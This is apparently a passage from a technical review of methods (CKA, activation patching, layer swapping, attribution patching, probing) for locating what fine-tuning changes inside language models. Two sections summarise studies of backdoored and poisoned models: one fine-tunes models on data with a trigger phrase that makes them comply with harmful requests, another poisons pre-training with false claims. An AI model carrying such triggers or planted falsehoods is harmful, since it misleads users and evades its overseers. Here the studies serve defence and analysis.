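$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{9{,}900^2}{9{,}900^2 + 99^2} \approx 0.9999$$

Without the large token, CKA would be close to 0. A token-level comparison of a base and a tuned model could likewise give scores near 1 throughout the middle layers, no matter how much tuning had rearranged the representations of the content tokens.

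A large vector in only one of the sets has the opposite effect. Suppose that 100 token vectors at one layer all have norm 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and that the next layer only increases the norm of the BOS vector to 100. CKA between the two layers is then about 0.1, so the heat map would show a sharp break there even though the other 99 vectors haven't changed.

Using only the last token of each text avoids both problems if that token isn't an outlier. Averaging over tokens is also safe if BOS is the only outlier, because CKA centres the data.

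### Changing the score without changing the function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) generalised the outlier problem in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They took a set of centred hidden states, made a copy, and moved some of the points in the copy a distance *c* in one direction. As *c* grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \text{mean of the unmoved points} \rVert^2}{\text{mean squared norm of all points}} \cdot \sqrt{D}$$

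where *ρ* is the share of points that stayed in place and *D* is a measure of how many directions the data use. The result holds whichever group counts as moved, because centring removes any shift common to all points. For a single outlier of average length among 10,000 points spread over 100 directions, the limit is about 10/9,999, or 0.001.

The moved group can also be an entire class. Suppose 100 directions each have 1% of the variance, and one of them separates positive reviews from negative ones. Moving all the positive reviews further out along that direction lowers CKA towards 0.1. The original classifier still works, with the same boundary and at least as wide a margin.

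Davari and colleagues point out that such a shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift. In a transformer, a very large shift would still have some effect, because each layer's input is a normalised copy of the residual stream and the shift would shrink everything else in that copy. But the researchers also developed an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers CKA without much changing a network's behaviour, so the weakness isn't limited to extreme shifts.

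Nguyen and colleagues traced the blocks in similarity heat maps of large networks to a few dominant data points. Recomputing the map without the inputs that have the largest norms would therefore help show whether a block or break depends on them. Procrustes distance or cosine-based RSA would be a useful second check, because neither gives high-variance directions as much weight as CKA does.

### Too few inputs

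CKA is also biased upward when there are few inputs and many dimensions. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their table of dot products has large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Two unrelated sets of vectors both produce such a table, so CKA scores them as similar.

Murphy and colleagues give an approximate formula for random matrices. When both sets have *P* dimensions and *N* inputs, it simplifies to

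$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P + N + 1}$$

At a width of 4,096, unrelated random data would have a similarity score of 0.93 with 300 inputs, 0.80 with 1,000 and still 0.29 with 10,000. Real hidden states usually concentrate in far fewer directions, which reduces this upward bias. If they were spread evenly over 50 directions, the score for 300 inputs would be about 0.14. The bias can therefore vary between a model's layers even though they have the same width, and it could create a false step in similarity where the effective rank changes.

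The correction, which Kornblith and colleagues adopted in a later version of their paper, uses an estimate that doesn't depend on the diagonals. The debiased score ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated data. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses a version that sets the diagonals to zero and works on small batches, which saves memory.

Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on fMRI scans. They compared layers of two image networks with people's brain activity for the same pictures, then shuffled the scans so they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA hardly changed. Debiased CKA fell to zero on the shuffled scans and was slightly positive on the correctly ordered ones. The same control is easy to run on a language model by shuffling the texts at one of the two layers being compared and measuring how much of the score remains.

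Even without bias, a small sample gives a noisy similarity score. For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images. Studies of language models often use a few hundred texts.

### Blocks in fine-tuned encoders

An early study of representational similarity in fine-tuned models found a clear break between layers in two of three encoders. Phang, Liu and Bowman (*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, 2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA on 12 language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared hidden states at the classifier token, the position the output head uses to make its prediction.

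Before tuning, ALBERT's neighbouring layers were very similar, and the similarity decreased gradually as layers got further apart. After tuning on one of the tasks, roughly the first 10 of its 24 layers formed one block and the last 14 another. The early block still resembled the untuned model, but the later one didn't resemble any untuned layer. Repeating the tuning with a different random seed produced a very similar later block.

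Nearly all the tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models had two blocks of layers. RoBERTa's were often more distinct, perhaps because ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, which makes an abrupt change between two layers harder. ELECTRA had at most faint blocks, and only on a few tasks. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be because ELECTRA learns in pre-training to detect replaced words, whereas the other two learn to fill in missing ones.

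High similarity among late layers suggests that they add little, but *No Free Efficiency* (2026) rightly cautions that it only shows that they preserve similar geometry. Phang and colleagues tested the late layers directly by feeding a middle layer's hidden state into the tuned output head, which amounts to deleting every layer above it. Deleting RoBERTa's top 4 layers hardly affected its accuracy in classifying Yelp reviews, which fell from 96.1% to 95.5%. ELECTRA did extremely badly after losing almost any number of layers, as its heat map would suggest.

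In the same study, skipping any one layer of RoBERTa often made little difference, except for the first, which several tasks depended on heavily. Skipping more than two consecutive layers in the middle seriously hurt performance on two sentence-comparison tasks, while sentiment classification could lose three or four before the damage was as large.

The deletion test supports the idea that these encoders determine the class well before the final layer, but it doesn't show whether decoders do the same. A decoder's last token has to predict a distribution over next words, whereas an encoder's classifier token only has to represent one label. Once that label accounts for most of the variation, CKA between later layers will be high almost automatically.

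### Breaks before fine-tuning

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) claim that breaks in an untuned model predict where fine-tuning matters, which would let one choose which layers to train before seeing any tuning data. Their main experiments began with five chat or instruction-tuned models, including LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the "untuned" models had already been tuned at least once. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets covering general instructions, school mathematics, yes-or-no questions and elementary science.

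Before tuning, each layer was given an average CKA score based on last-token hidden states, with a low score marking a break. After tuning, the pre-tuning weights were restored in a group of five consecutive layers, and the loss was measured on test data. A large rise in loss meant that the tuned model depended heavily on what those layers had learned during tuning.

The curves were similar across datasets but varied between models. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the loss peaked when the researchers restored the middle layers, both for general instructions and for science questions. Restoring layers with low CKA tended to produce high loss. In this model, the rank correlation between CKA and loss was −0.84 for both yes-or-no questions and mathematics.

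Liu and colleagues describe these as the layers that change most during fine-tuning, but restoring old weights measures how much performance depends on the changes in a group of layers, not how large those changes are. A small change could affect performance more than a large one elsewhere. The test also doesn't show where the tuned model's hidden states differ most from the original's, which is often in the late layers.

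The correlations are also weaker evidence than their size suggests. Neighbouring groups share four of their five layers, which smooths the loss curve, and two smooth curves with a bump in the middle will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. With groups of three layers, the correlations fell to −0.70 and −0.64. Some of the test sets also had only 300 examples, which could substantially bias the CKA scores if they were computed on those sets.

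Their interventions are better evidence. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, training only the five layers with the lowest CKA reduced the loss faster over the first 50 steps than training the five with the highest, and almost as fast as training the whole model. They then fine-tuned three models on data with a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4 rated as maximally harmful.

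| Model | All layers trained | Five highest-CKA layers frozen | Five lowest-CKA layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Freezing either set of five layers helped, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. Freezing the low-CKA layers worked better in all three models, and with a second trigger phrase the gap in Phi-3-Mini was wider, at 46.7% to 16.3%. The results would be more convincing with a comparison against randomly chosen layers or layers at a similar depth, because the five highest-CKA layers may just be an unusually bad choice.

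### What the break might be doing

Liu and colleagues traced the breaks to the three principal components with the most variation, and removed them to try to learn what they do. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, they subtracted the top component from the hidden states at layer 12, a break layer, and let the model continue its answer to a science question. In their main example, the model gave the answer without its usual introductory phrase. When they removed three components, it explained and assessed each option, and removing ten changed little more. The same removals at layers 6 and 20 didn't affect the final answers.

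The evidence about format is fairly solid. Removing the top component left the meaning of 87% of responses unchanged. Of all responses, 62% changed in their stock phrases, 21% changed in other wording and 17% stayed identical. Liu and colleagues also conclude that the second and third components turn reasoning into a conclusion, but this claim seems to rest on a handful of examples. In one, about where humans survive most easily, the model gave the right answer first and then a longer explanation. This could equally be a change in verbosity.

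Another recent heat map doesn't show the same breaks. In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared layers to decide which hidden states to pass to a small model that drafts text for a larger one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had several breaks, with two large blocks in the middle. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models Liu and colleagues used, was nearly uniform apart from its first and last layers.

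Their method might explain the uniformity. They averaged tokens from 200 conversations into only 32 rows per layer, and the formula for random data gives a score of 0.99 even for 32 unrelated rows of width 4,096. If one of the rows included BOS tokens, a massive activation could also have dominated the tables throughout the middle layers and produced breaks at the layers where it appears and disappears. The location of the breaks in this model remains uncertain until someone repeats both analyses with the same tokens and a debiased score.

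### Why a break need not lose information

Even a break that survives every correction can leave all the information in place. Suppose that a layer records three yes-or-no properties of a text as *a*, *b* and *c*, each either 1 or −1, and that all eight combinations are equally common. The next layer replaces them with three products:

$$(a,\; b,\; c) \;\longrightarrow\; (ab,\; bc,\; abc)$$

The original values can be recovered from the products, because $a = bc \cdot abc$, $b = ab \cdot a$ and $c = ab \cdot abc$. But each product is uncorrelated with each of the original values, so $Y^\top X$ and CKA are both zero. CCA would also be zero, and Procrustes distance would be 2, its maximum.

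The accuracy of a linear probe for *a* would fall from 100% to 50%, but a small non-linear probe or a later layer could recover *a* by multiplying two coordinates.

A single transformer layer is unlikely to recode its input this completely, because the residual connection keeps the old values unless the layer cancels them. More realistically, a layer leaves the old coordinates alone and adds a new one. If the old hidden states have a total variance of 1, spread evenly over 10 directions, and the new coordinate has a variance of 10, CKA across the layer is about 0.03, even though the new hidden states contain all the old information plus the result of the layer's computation.

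## Which layers the behaviour depends on

Unlike probes and similarity scores, activation patching tests which layers a tuned model's behaviour depends on. It replaces some hidden states in one run with those from another and measures the effect on the output.

*PatchLens* (2026) explains activation patching with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the hidden states from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, substituting a saved state at one layer and one position. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If the answer doesn't change, *PatchLens* concludes that the information was elsewhere. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the saved state may contain the information while later layers take their answer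 from another position.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and the way a prompt is corrupted can also make quite different components look important. For example, if one patch raises the log-odds of "Paris" from −6 to −3 and a second raises them from −3 to 0, the two are equally important when measured in log-odds. But the first raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.2% to 5% and the second from 5% to 50%, so the second looks about ten times as important when measured in probability.

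### Patching between two models

To study fine-tuning, researchers give the base and tuned models the same prompt and copy hidden states from the tuned model into the base model. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that this shows where information takes effect during a run. The method doesn't show which weights training changed to put the information there.

A convenient way to report the result is the share of the tuned model's advantage that the patch recovers:

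$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{base}}}{Y_{\text{tuned}} - Y_{\text{base}}}$$

*Y* can be any score of the output, such as the logit of the tuned model's preferred next token minus the logit of the base model's preferred next token.

Many studies patch every token position in a layer at once. Doing this after layer 8 of a 16-layer model creates a hybrid of the tuned model's lower half and the base model's upper half. A large effect at layer 8 therefore reflects everything that tuning did in layers 1 to 8, and is little evidence about layer 8 itself.

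If tuning made each of the 16 layers independently add 0.5 logits to the score, whole-layer patching would raise the score by 0.5 logits after layer 1, 4 after layer 8 and 8 after layer 16. Anyone looking for the largest gain would pick the last layer, though all 16 contribute equally.

The end of the curve is also fixed in advance. The recovered share there should be close to 1, because a patch after the last layer gives the base model all of the tuned model's final hidden states, and only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix still come from the base model. If the curve peaks at a middle layer and then falls, the hybrid at the peak must score higher than the tuned model. This can happen if, for example, the tuned model's upper layers partly counteract its lower ones. Such a peak marks the depth at which a transfer between these two models works best, but the behaviour may depend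 on many other layers as well.

### Swapping the upper layers

Layer swapping builds these hybrids deliberately and runs all four combinations of lower and upper layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used it to ask whether a change in the late layers works without the earlier changes that training made alongside it. Writing *Y*(lower, upper) for the score of a hybrid, he compared the effect of swapping in the tuned upper layers on top of each lower half:

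$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(\text{base}, \text{tuned}) - Y(\text{base}, \text{base})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{tuned}} = Y(\text{tuned}, \text{tuned}) - Y(\text{tuned}, \text{base})$$

The difference $C = \Delta_{\text{tuned}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$ is positive if the late change works better on the tuned model's earlier computation than on the base model's, and near zero if it works equally well on both.

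Zhou measured the effect of the tuned upper layers in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was cut at about 60% depth, and the effect was measured at the first token where the two models in a pair disagreed. The tuned upper layers added 0.76 logits on top of the base model's lower layers and 2.44 on top of the tuned model's, so about two-thirds of their effect in the tuned model depended on earlier tuned layers. By contrast, the upper layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned for mathematics, added 3.43 logits on top of the base model's lower layers and 3.28 on top of its own when tested on mathematics prompts. A patching study might report a large late effect in either kind of model, and distinguishing the two cases would require also running the tuned upper layers on the base model's lower layers.

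*C* was positive in all five pairs at every boundary from 40% depth to the last layer. On average, it was largest at 50%, at 1.80 logits, and fell to 0.34 when only the last layer was swapped. Some decline is expected, because a later boundary leaves fewer tuned layers above it. Zhou also tested whether the two models differed only by a rotation of their coordinates, by fitting a rotation between them on half the prompts. On the other half, applying the rotation changed *C* only from 1.609 to 1.615.

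These controls are better than most in this area, but Zhou tested the hybrids on single tokens rather than having them write whole answers. The test also doesn't identify a narrow place in the model. It mostly shows that early and late changes work together.

### Which positions carry the behaviour

One can also divide the computation by token position. While a model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped these caches between tuned models and their base models. The three base models were already instruction-tuned, and the tuned versions were trained with LoRA on 12 behaviours, such as always answering in German.

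They ran the exchange both ways. Giving the base model the tuned model's cache tests whether the cache is sufficient for the behaviour. Giving the tuned model the base model's cache tests whether the behaviour relies on it. All four outcomes occurred:

| | Behaviour relies on the tuned cache | Behaviour survives without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuned cache is sufficient** | German answers, refusals, most misalignment | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
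| **Tuned cache is not sufficient** | Misalignment on Qwen, if the last prompt token is left out | Extracting data as JSON, converting spelling to pronunciation |

Patching into the base model tests only sufficiency, so necessity needs a separate test. Removing the tuned cache may have had so little effect in Llama because its base model already reasoned step by step fairly often.

Some of the losses may be due to damage rather than the removal of a behaviour. When Loos and Eberle ran a model tuned for semantic parsing on the base model's cache for the whole text, 17–41% of its answers collapsed into repetition. The pattern also depends on the training method, as behaviours such as answering in German relied less on the cache with full fine-tuning or higher learning rates.

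The cache covers every layer, so this experiment can't show which layers the behaviour depends on. However, much of the transfer came from a few positions, especially the system prompt, the markers of the chat format and the last token of the prompt, so a depth profile computed at some other position could miss the behaviour at every layer.

### A mid-layer bottleneck for preferences?

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, makes the most direct claim of a causal bottleneck in a tuned model. The study compared Llama-3.2-1B with its Instruct version on 80 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, in which people had marked one answer as better. The score was the preferred answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's:

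$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Patching the Instruct model's hidden states into the base model raised this score most at the middle layers and little at the early and late ones. Chaudhury concluded that preference tuning acts through a "mid-layer bottleneck".

The small contribution from the late layers is puzzling, because a patch after the last layer should have reproduced nearly all of the Instruct model's advantage if it covered all positions. Either the patches covered only some positions, or the Instruct model had little advantage on this metric and the middle-layer hybrids outscored both models. In either case, the result would not show that the Instruct model gets its preferences from the middle layers.

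Chaudhury's second line of evidence is a LASSO regression, which predicts an outcome from several variables while penalising the total size of their coefficients:

$$\min_w \lVert Y - Xw \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

For each pair of answers, *X* holds the distance between the two models' hidden states at each of the 16 layers, and *Y* holds the gain from patching. LASSO gave only layer 8 a nonzero coefficient. But its penalty is designed to produce zeros, and a larger *λ* produces more of them. Distances at neighbouring layers should also be strongly correlated, since the residual stream carries differences from one layer to the next. When several variables are nearly interchangeable, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the rest, so with a different set of 80 pairs it might have kept layer 7 or layer 10 instead.

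The coefficient is also negative, at −0.18, so pairs on which the two models differed more at layer 8 tended to gain less from patching. One would expect the opposite if a bigger change at this layer meant a bigger gain in preferred behaviour, and Chaudhury doesn't explain the result.

For the third result, which concerns rank, Chaudhury patched in only the top four principal components of the tuned model's hidden states at layer 9. The score was 161.6, against 160.3 for the full hidden states. Chaudhury writes that these four components hold about 15% of the variance, but the results table gives a ratio of 0.986. The two figures can't describe the same matrix. Perhaps the larger one includes the BOS token, which has a massive activation, and the smaller one excludes it.

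A score of 160 is also suspiciously large. If it is in natural logarithms, the preferred answer would be $e^{160}$ times as likely as the rejected one. The patching procedure may partly explain this. Chaudhury reports that hidden states recorded on the preferred answer raised the score and those recorded on the rejected answer lowered it. If the patch supplies hidden states from the preferred answer while the model is scoring the rejected one, the model will predict the wrong words, and the rejected answer's probability will fall sharply. This would happen with any two texts, even without preference tuning.

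A simple control is to record the *base* model's own hidden states on the preferred answer and patch those in. If the score rises just as much, tuning did not cause the rise. Chaudhury's tests included random activations and replacing a hidden state with itself, but neither would show whether tuning was the cause.

Even a clean result would be hard to attribute to preference optimisation. The study describes the Instruct model as a product of supervised fine-tuning in one place and of DPO in another, and comparing it with the base model measures the combined effect of everything Meta did between the two. One pair of small models and 80 examples provide weak evidence for the claim, but it is worth testing as a hypothesis.

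*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) uses a better design to test rank. It patches along the directions in which the tuned and base models differ, rather than those in which the tuned model's states vary most, and it measures accuracy. At layer 18, patching 16 such directions brought the base model to about 91–94% of the tuned model's accuracy. That share somewhat overstates the patch's effect, because the base model scored 36.3% without any patch. The result is still decent evidence that a low-dimensional change can account for most of what a model learned from tuning on one task.

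### Scoring single components

Patching a whole layer doesn't show which attention head or feed-forward network matters. Patching every component separately would, but each patch needs a new run. Attribution patching avoids those runs by estimating each patch's effect from the gradient, which measures how much the score would respond to a tiny change in each activation. The estimate is the gradient multiplied by the change the patch would make. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to produce estimates for every component.

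Edge attribution patching (EAP) does this for connections. Because the residual stream is a sum, every component's input contains a separate contribution from each earlier component, and each such contribution is an edge. The score of the edge from *u* to *v* is

$$S_{u \to v} = \left| \, \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \nabla_{v} Y(x) \cdot \Delta_{u \to v}(x) \right] \right|$$

where $\Delta_{u \to v}$ is the change in *v*'s input when *u* sees a corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v Y$ is the gradient of the score at that input.

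EAP's estimate treats the model as linear, so it can fail for large changes to activations. Suppose two heads supply the same fact and later layers need only one of them. The gradient for each may be close to zero, so EAP would rank both as unimportant even though removing both would break the behaviour.

### Where tuning changes a model and where the task depends on it

Li, Sen and colleagues used EAP to test whether the layers that fine-tuning changes most are also the ones the task depends on (*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, 2026). They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation, with two datasets per task.

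The KL divergence between the base and tuned models' attention weights, which measures how far two probability distributions differ, averaged about 7–10 in the layers of Llama-3.2-1B but only 0–1 in Llama-2-7B. How it was spread across the layers depended on the task. When an answer was read from every layer with the logit lens, tuning mostly improved the answers from later layers. Token-level CKA, which measures how similar two models' representations are, showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, in all four models and on all six datasets. CKA between the base and tuned models was apparently around 0.7 to 0.9 there.

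To find the important components, Li and colleagues corrupted each input by masking what the task needed, such as the word "tedious" in a film review, and kept the 400 edges with the highest edge attribution patching (EAP) scores. These scores were concentrated in fewer layers than the changes in attention, and the layers with the most important edges were often not those whose attention had changed most. The researchers conclude that the size of a change is only weakly correlated with causal importance.

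This claim rests on comparing the plots by eye, without a correlation coefficient. I would expect some mismatch anyway, because the two methods measure different things. EAP scores show what the tuned model needs to do the task, including abilities that the base model already had. A layer that recognises negation can be essential to sentiment classification without changing during tuning. Restoring the old weights in a few layers, as Liu and colleagues did in their study of breaks in CKA, tests more directly whether the task depends on what tuning changed.

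If the matrices include the first token, the late drop in the CKA curves may also partly reflect CKA becoming more sensitive to changes in the other tokens. In models such as Llama, the first token's massive activation could hide those changes throughout the middle layers, but much less so near the output. Recomputing the curves without the first token would settle this.

Li and colleagues tested the edges by intervening on them. Keeping only the top 400 and setting the rest to zero preserved at least 90% of performance. Corrupting the top 400 reduced performance by 79–86%, while corrupting 400 random edges reduced it by 44–67%. The drop from corrupting random edges is surprisingly large, because Llama-2-7B has more than half a million edges by any usual count, so 400 is fewer than one in a thousand. Either the model is far more fragile than one would think or the intervention disturbs more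 than the chosen edges.

The behaviour is also localised only in a relative sense. The importance scores may be concentrated in a few layers, but the top 400 edges reach a good part of the model. They involved 80–109 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, depending on the dataset, and 132–167 of the 512 in Llama-3.2-1B.

### Freezing the shared components

Li and colleagues also trained models on one task and then another. Across pairs of dissimilar tasks, training on one tended to harm performance on the other more when the two shared more of their important components. The relationship is loose. Llama-3.2-1B lost 87% of its performance on one translation dataset after training on Yelp reviews (27% overlap), but only 2% of its performance on Yelp reviews after training on conversational questions (26% overlap).

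One experiment tested whether the shared components caused the harm by freezing them, training the remaining weights on the first task and measuring performance on the second. The changes below are relative to ordinary full fine-tuning.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Translation | Question answering | +3.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Question answering | Translation | +45.7% |
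| Llama-3.2-1B | Sentiment | Translation | +7.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Sentiment | Question answering | +41.9% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Question answering | Translation | +84.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Translation | Question answering | +44.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Translation | Sentiment | +2.1% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Sentiment | Question answering | +83.8% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Sentiment | Translation | +78.0% |

Freezing helped in all nine cases, but the percentage gains make the recovery look larger than it was because they are relative to scores that had already dropped. In the main experiment, Qwen2-0.5B lost 72% of its score on one question-answering dataset after sentiment training. If the 83.8% gain refers to this case, freezing would have raised the score from 28% to about 51% of its original value.

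The experiment shows that protecting these components reduces forgetting, but not that they matter more than others, since freezing almost any large part of a model should reduce forgetting to some degree. Testing that would require a comparison run that freezes the same number of weights elsewhere. The results also omit how well the frozen models learned the new task, and a model that learned less would forget less.

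### Training on false statements

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, used both similarity measures and causal tests to find where in a model a false answer replaced the true one. They used a different training regime, continuing the pre-training of Qwen2.5 models on text that repeated false claims, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. When at least 90% of the examples were false, the models gave the false answer to 79–91% of the questions.

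CKA between clean and poisoned checkpoints dropped in the earliest and last layers and stayed fairly high in between. Churina and colleagues patched the poisoned model by copying in the clean model's hidden state at the last prompt token, one layer at a time. Patching early layers had little effect, despite their drop in CKA. Recovery was greatest around layers 19–24 of 24 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 29–36 of 36 in the 3-billion-parameter model.

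This patching experiment can't establish that the early changes were harmless and the late ones did the damage. Near the top of the model, the clean model's hidden state at the last position already contains its answer, so copying that state over has to restore the answer. Near the bottom, the same position still contains little information from the rest of the question. If poisoning had changed how the early layers process the word "hockey", the evidence would be at the position of that word, which the experiment didn't patch. Churina and colleagues say that their interventions don't establish full causal necessity across positions.

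Removing single attention heads is a more specific test. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the heads with the largest effects were clustered in the late layers, which agrees with the patching results. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, some influential heads were much earlier, including in layer 1. Whether the behaviour depends mainly on late layers may therefore vary with model size.

They also report that patching works less well on strongly held false answers, but their correlations seem to imply the reverse. In the larger model, the gain from patching correlates at −0.74 with the baseline preference for the *true* answer, so the gain tended to be largest on questions where the model most strongly preferred the false answer. Those questions also had the most room to improve.

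### What would establish a causal bottleneck

To test whether a tuned behaviour passes through a few directions at, say, layer 14 of a 32-layer model, researchers can take the difference between the tuned and base models' hidden states at that layer and add only the part along those directions to the base model. If the behaviour does pass through them, this should produce most of it. The patch is limited to those directions because patching a whole layer will produce the behaviour at a high enough layer even if there is no bottleneck.

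Removing the same part from the tuned model should then make the behaviour disappear. If the behaviour persists, layer 14 is only one of several routes to it. The tuned model should still predict ordinary text about as well as it did before the removal, since otherwise the removal may have damaged the model in general.

Patches of the same rank and size at other depths should have clearly less effect than the patch at layer 14. The residual stream complicates this comparison because whatever layer 14 writes normally persists at layers 15 and 16. A real bottleneck would therefore probably appear as a range of layers with a fairly sharp beginning and end, and a single spike would be suspicious. Random directions of equal length at layer 14 should also have little effect, as should differences between two prompts unrelated to the behaviour.

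The directions must come from one set of prompts and the scores from another, or the patch may only fit the examples that produced it. The test must then be repeated with other training seeds and model families, because two runs with the same data can learn the same answers through different combinations of early and late layers. In Zhou's experiments, replacing a plain instruction such as "answer in JSON" with an invented code word made the late layers depend more on the tuned early ones, although the target answers were identical.

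## What supervised fine-tuning changes, layer by layer

When researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, they usually find the largest differences near the output. Earlier studies found this pattern in BERT, and newer work finds it in decoders too. The pattern doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning created a bottleneck or caused forgetting in those layers, or that they are the right ones to train.

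### The top layers of BERT

The survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports an early finding that three epochs of fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, changed BERT's last two layers most. These changes mainly made attention focus on a separator token.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT separately on MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing (finding which word each word depends on grammatically). They compared the hidden states of 5,000 tokens before and after tuning, using RSA with cosine similarity.

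On Wikipedia sentences, the MNLI model hardly differed from the base until the very top, and its second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the base. The SQuAD model resembled the base up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5, so fine-tuning does not always change only the top layers.

To test how many layers needed to change, Merchant and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they froze the lower layers and trained only those above them. MNLI accuracy held up until the freeze reached the last two layers. SQuAD scores dropped significantly once three or fewer layers could change, and parsing scores dropped with even fewer layers frozen. The layers that changed most were therefore roughly the ones that had to change, which similarity curves alone couldn't have shown.

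Both the MNLI and SQuAD models changed much more on text from their own training domain than on Wikipedia sentences. A study that compares a base and a tuned model only on general text may therefore underestimate what tuning did.

Merchant and colleagues also trained probes for eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and the types of named entities. No probe lost more than 3 points after any of the three kinds of tuning, whereas a randomly initialised BERT scored 6 to 41 points below the trained one. They conclude that tuning did not cause catastrophic forgetting (a severe loss of earlier abilities). That seems right, although several drops exceeded the 0.7-point variation between tuning runs, so some properties probably became slightly harder for probes to detect.

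### Linguistic information after tuning

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) found that BERT was more stable under fine-tuning than RoBERTa and XLNet, two other pre-trained transformers of the same size. They fine-tuned each model on six GLUE tasks and trained linear probes for parts of speech, phrase boundaries and semantic tags at every layer.

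In BERT, the probes did as well as before fine-tuning up to about layer 9 on most tasks. In RoBERTa and XLNet, accuracy began to fall at around layer 5, in the worst cases by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. But the best layer of each tuned model was still within 2% of the untuned model's accuracy, and the lower layers kept the information in a form the probes could read.

The drop was larger after tuning on sentiment, MNLI and a question-answering task than after the other three tasks. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the other three depend more on linguistic knowledge. Those three also have fewer than 6,000 training examples each, while the first three have more than 60,000 each, so the models may have changed less because they had less training.

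They also removed half of each network's layers and measured accuracy on MNLI:

| Model | All layers | Without the top 6 | Without the bottom 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.0% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| RoBERTa | 86.4% | 84.4% | 61.6% |
| XLNet | 86.0% | 83.5% | 68.1% |

Durrani and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's large loss in the last column to the linguistic information in its lower layers. But removing those layers also feeds raw embeddings into a layer that never received them in pre-training, and this may hurt RoBERTa's performance more than BERT's.

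Fine-tuning can make information harder to recover from a layer, depending on the task. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, probed BERT's last layer for the function of prepositions, such as whether "in" indicates a place or a time. Probe accuracy was 87.8% before fine-tuning. It rose to 89.6% after fine-tuning on that task and to 88.5% after a closely related one, but fell to 83.2% after part-of-speech tagging. Tagging puts all prepositions in one class, so fine-tuning on it can push their representations closer together.

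Zhou and Srikumar nevertheless conclude that tuning only "slightly" changes the higher layers, because the distances between pairs of label clusters before and after tuning had a correlation above 0.5 even in those layers. That reading is generous, since at a correlation of 0.5 the original distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones.

### Base and tuned decoders

The BERT models had new output layers that produced labels or marked spans of text. A tuned decoder still predicts the next token, like its base model, so it might not change in the same layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. For most measurements, they averaged each text's hidden states over its tokens. They aimed for 1,000 texts from each of seven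 benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, general knowledge and other subjects.

They chose these two families to isolate supervised fine-tuning from preference optimisation. Their appendix wrongly lists OLMo-2-Instruct as trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Its developer, Ai2, followed that stage with DPO and reinforcement learning. But Ai2 also released the checkpoints from before those later stages, and the main text refers to "SFT versions", so the measurements may well come from the right models.

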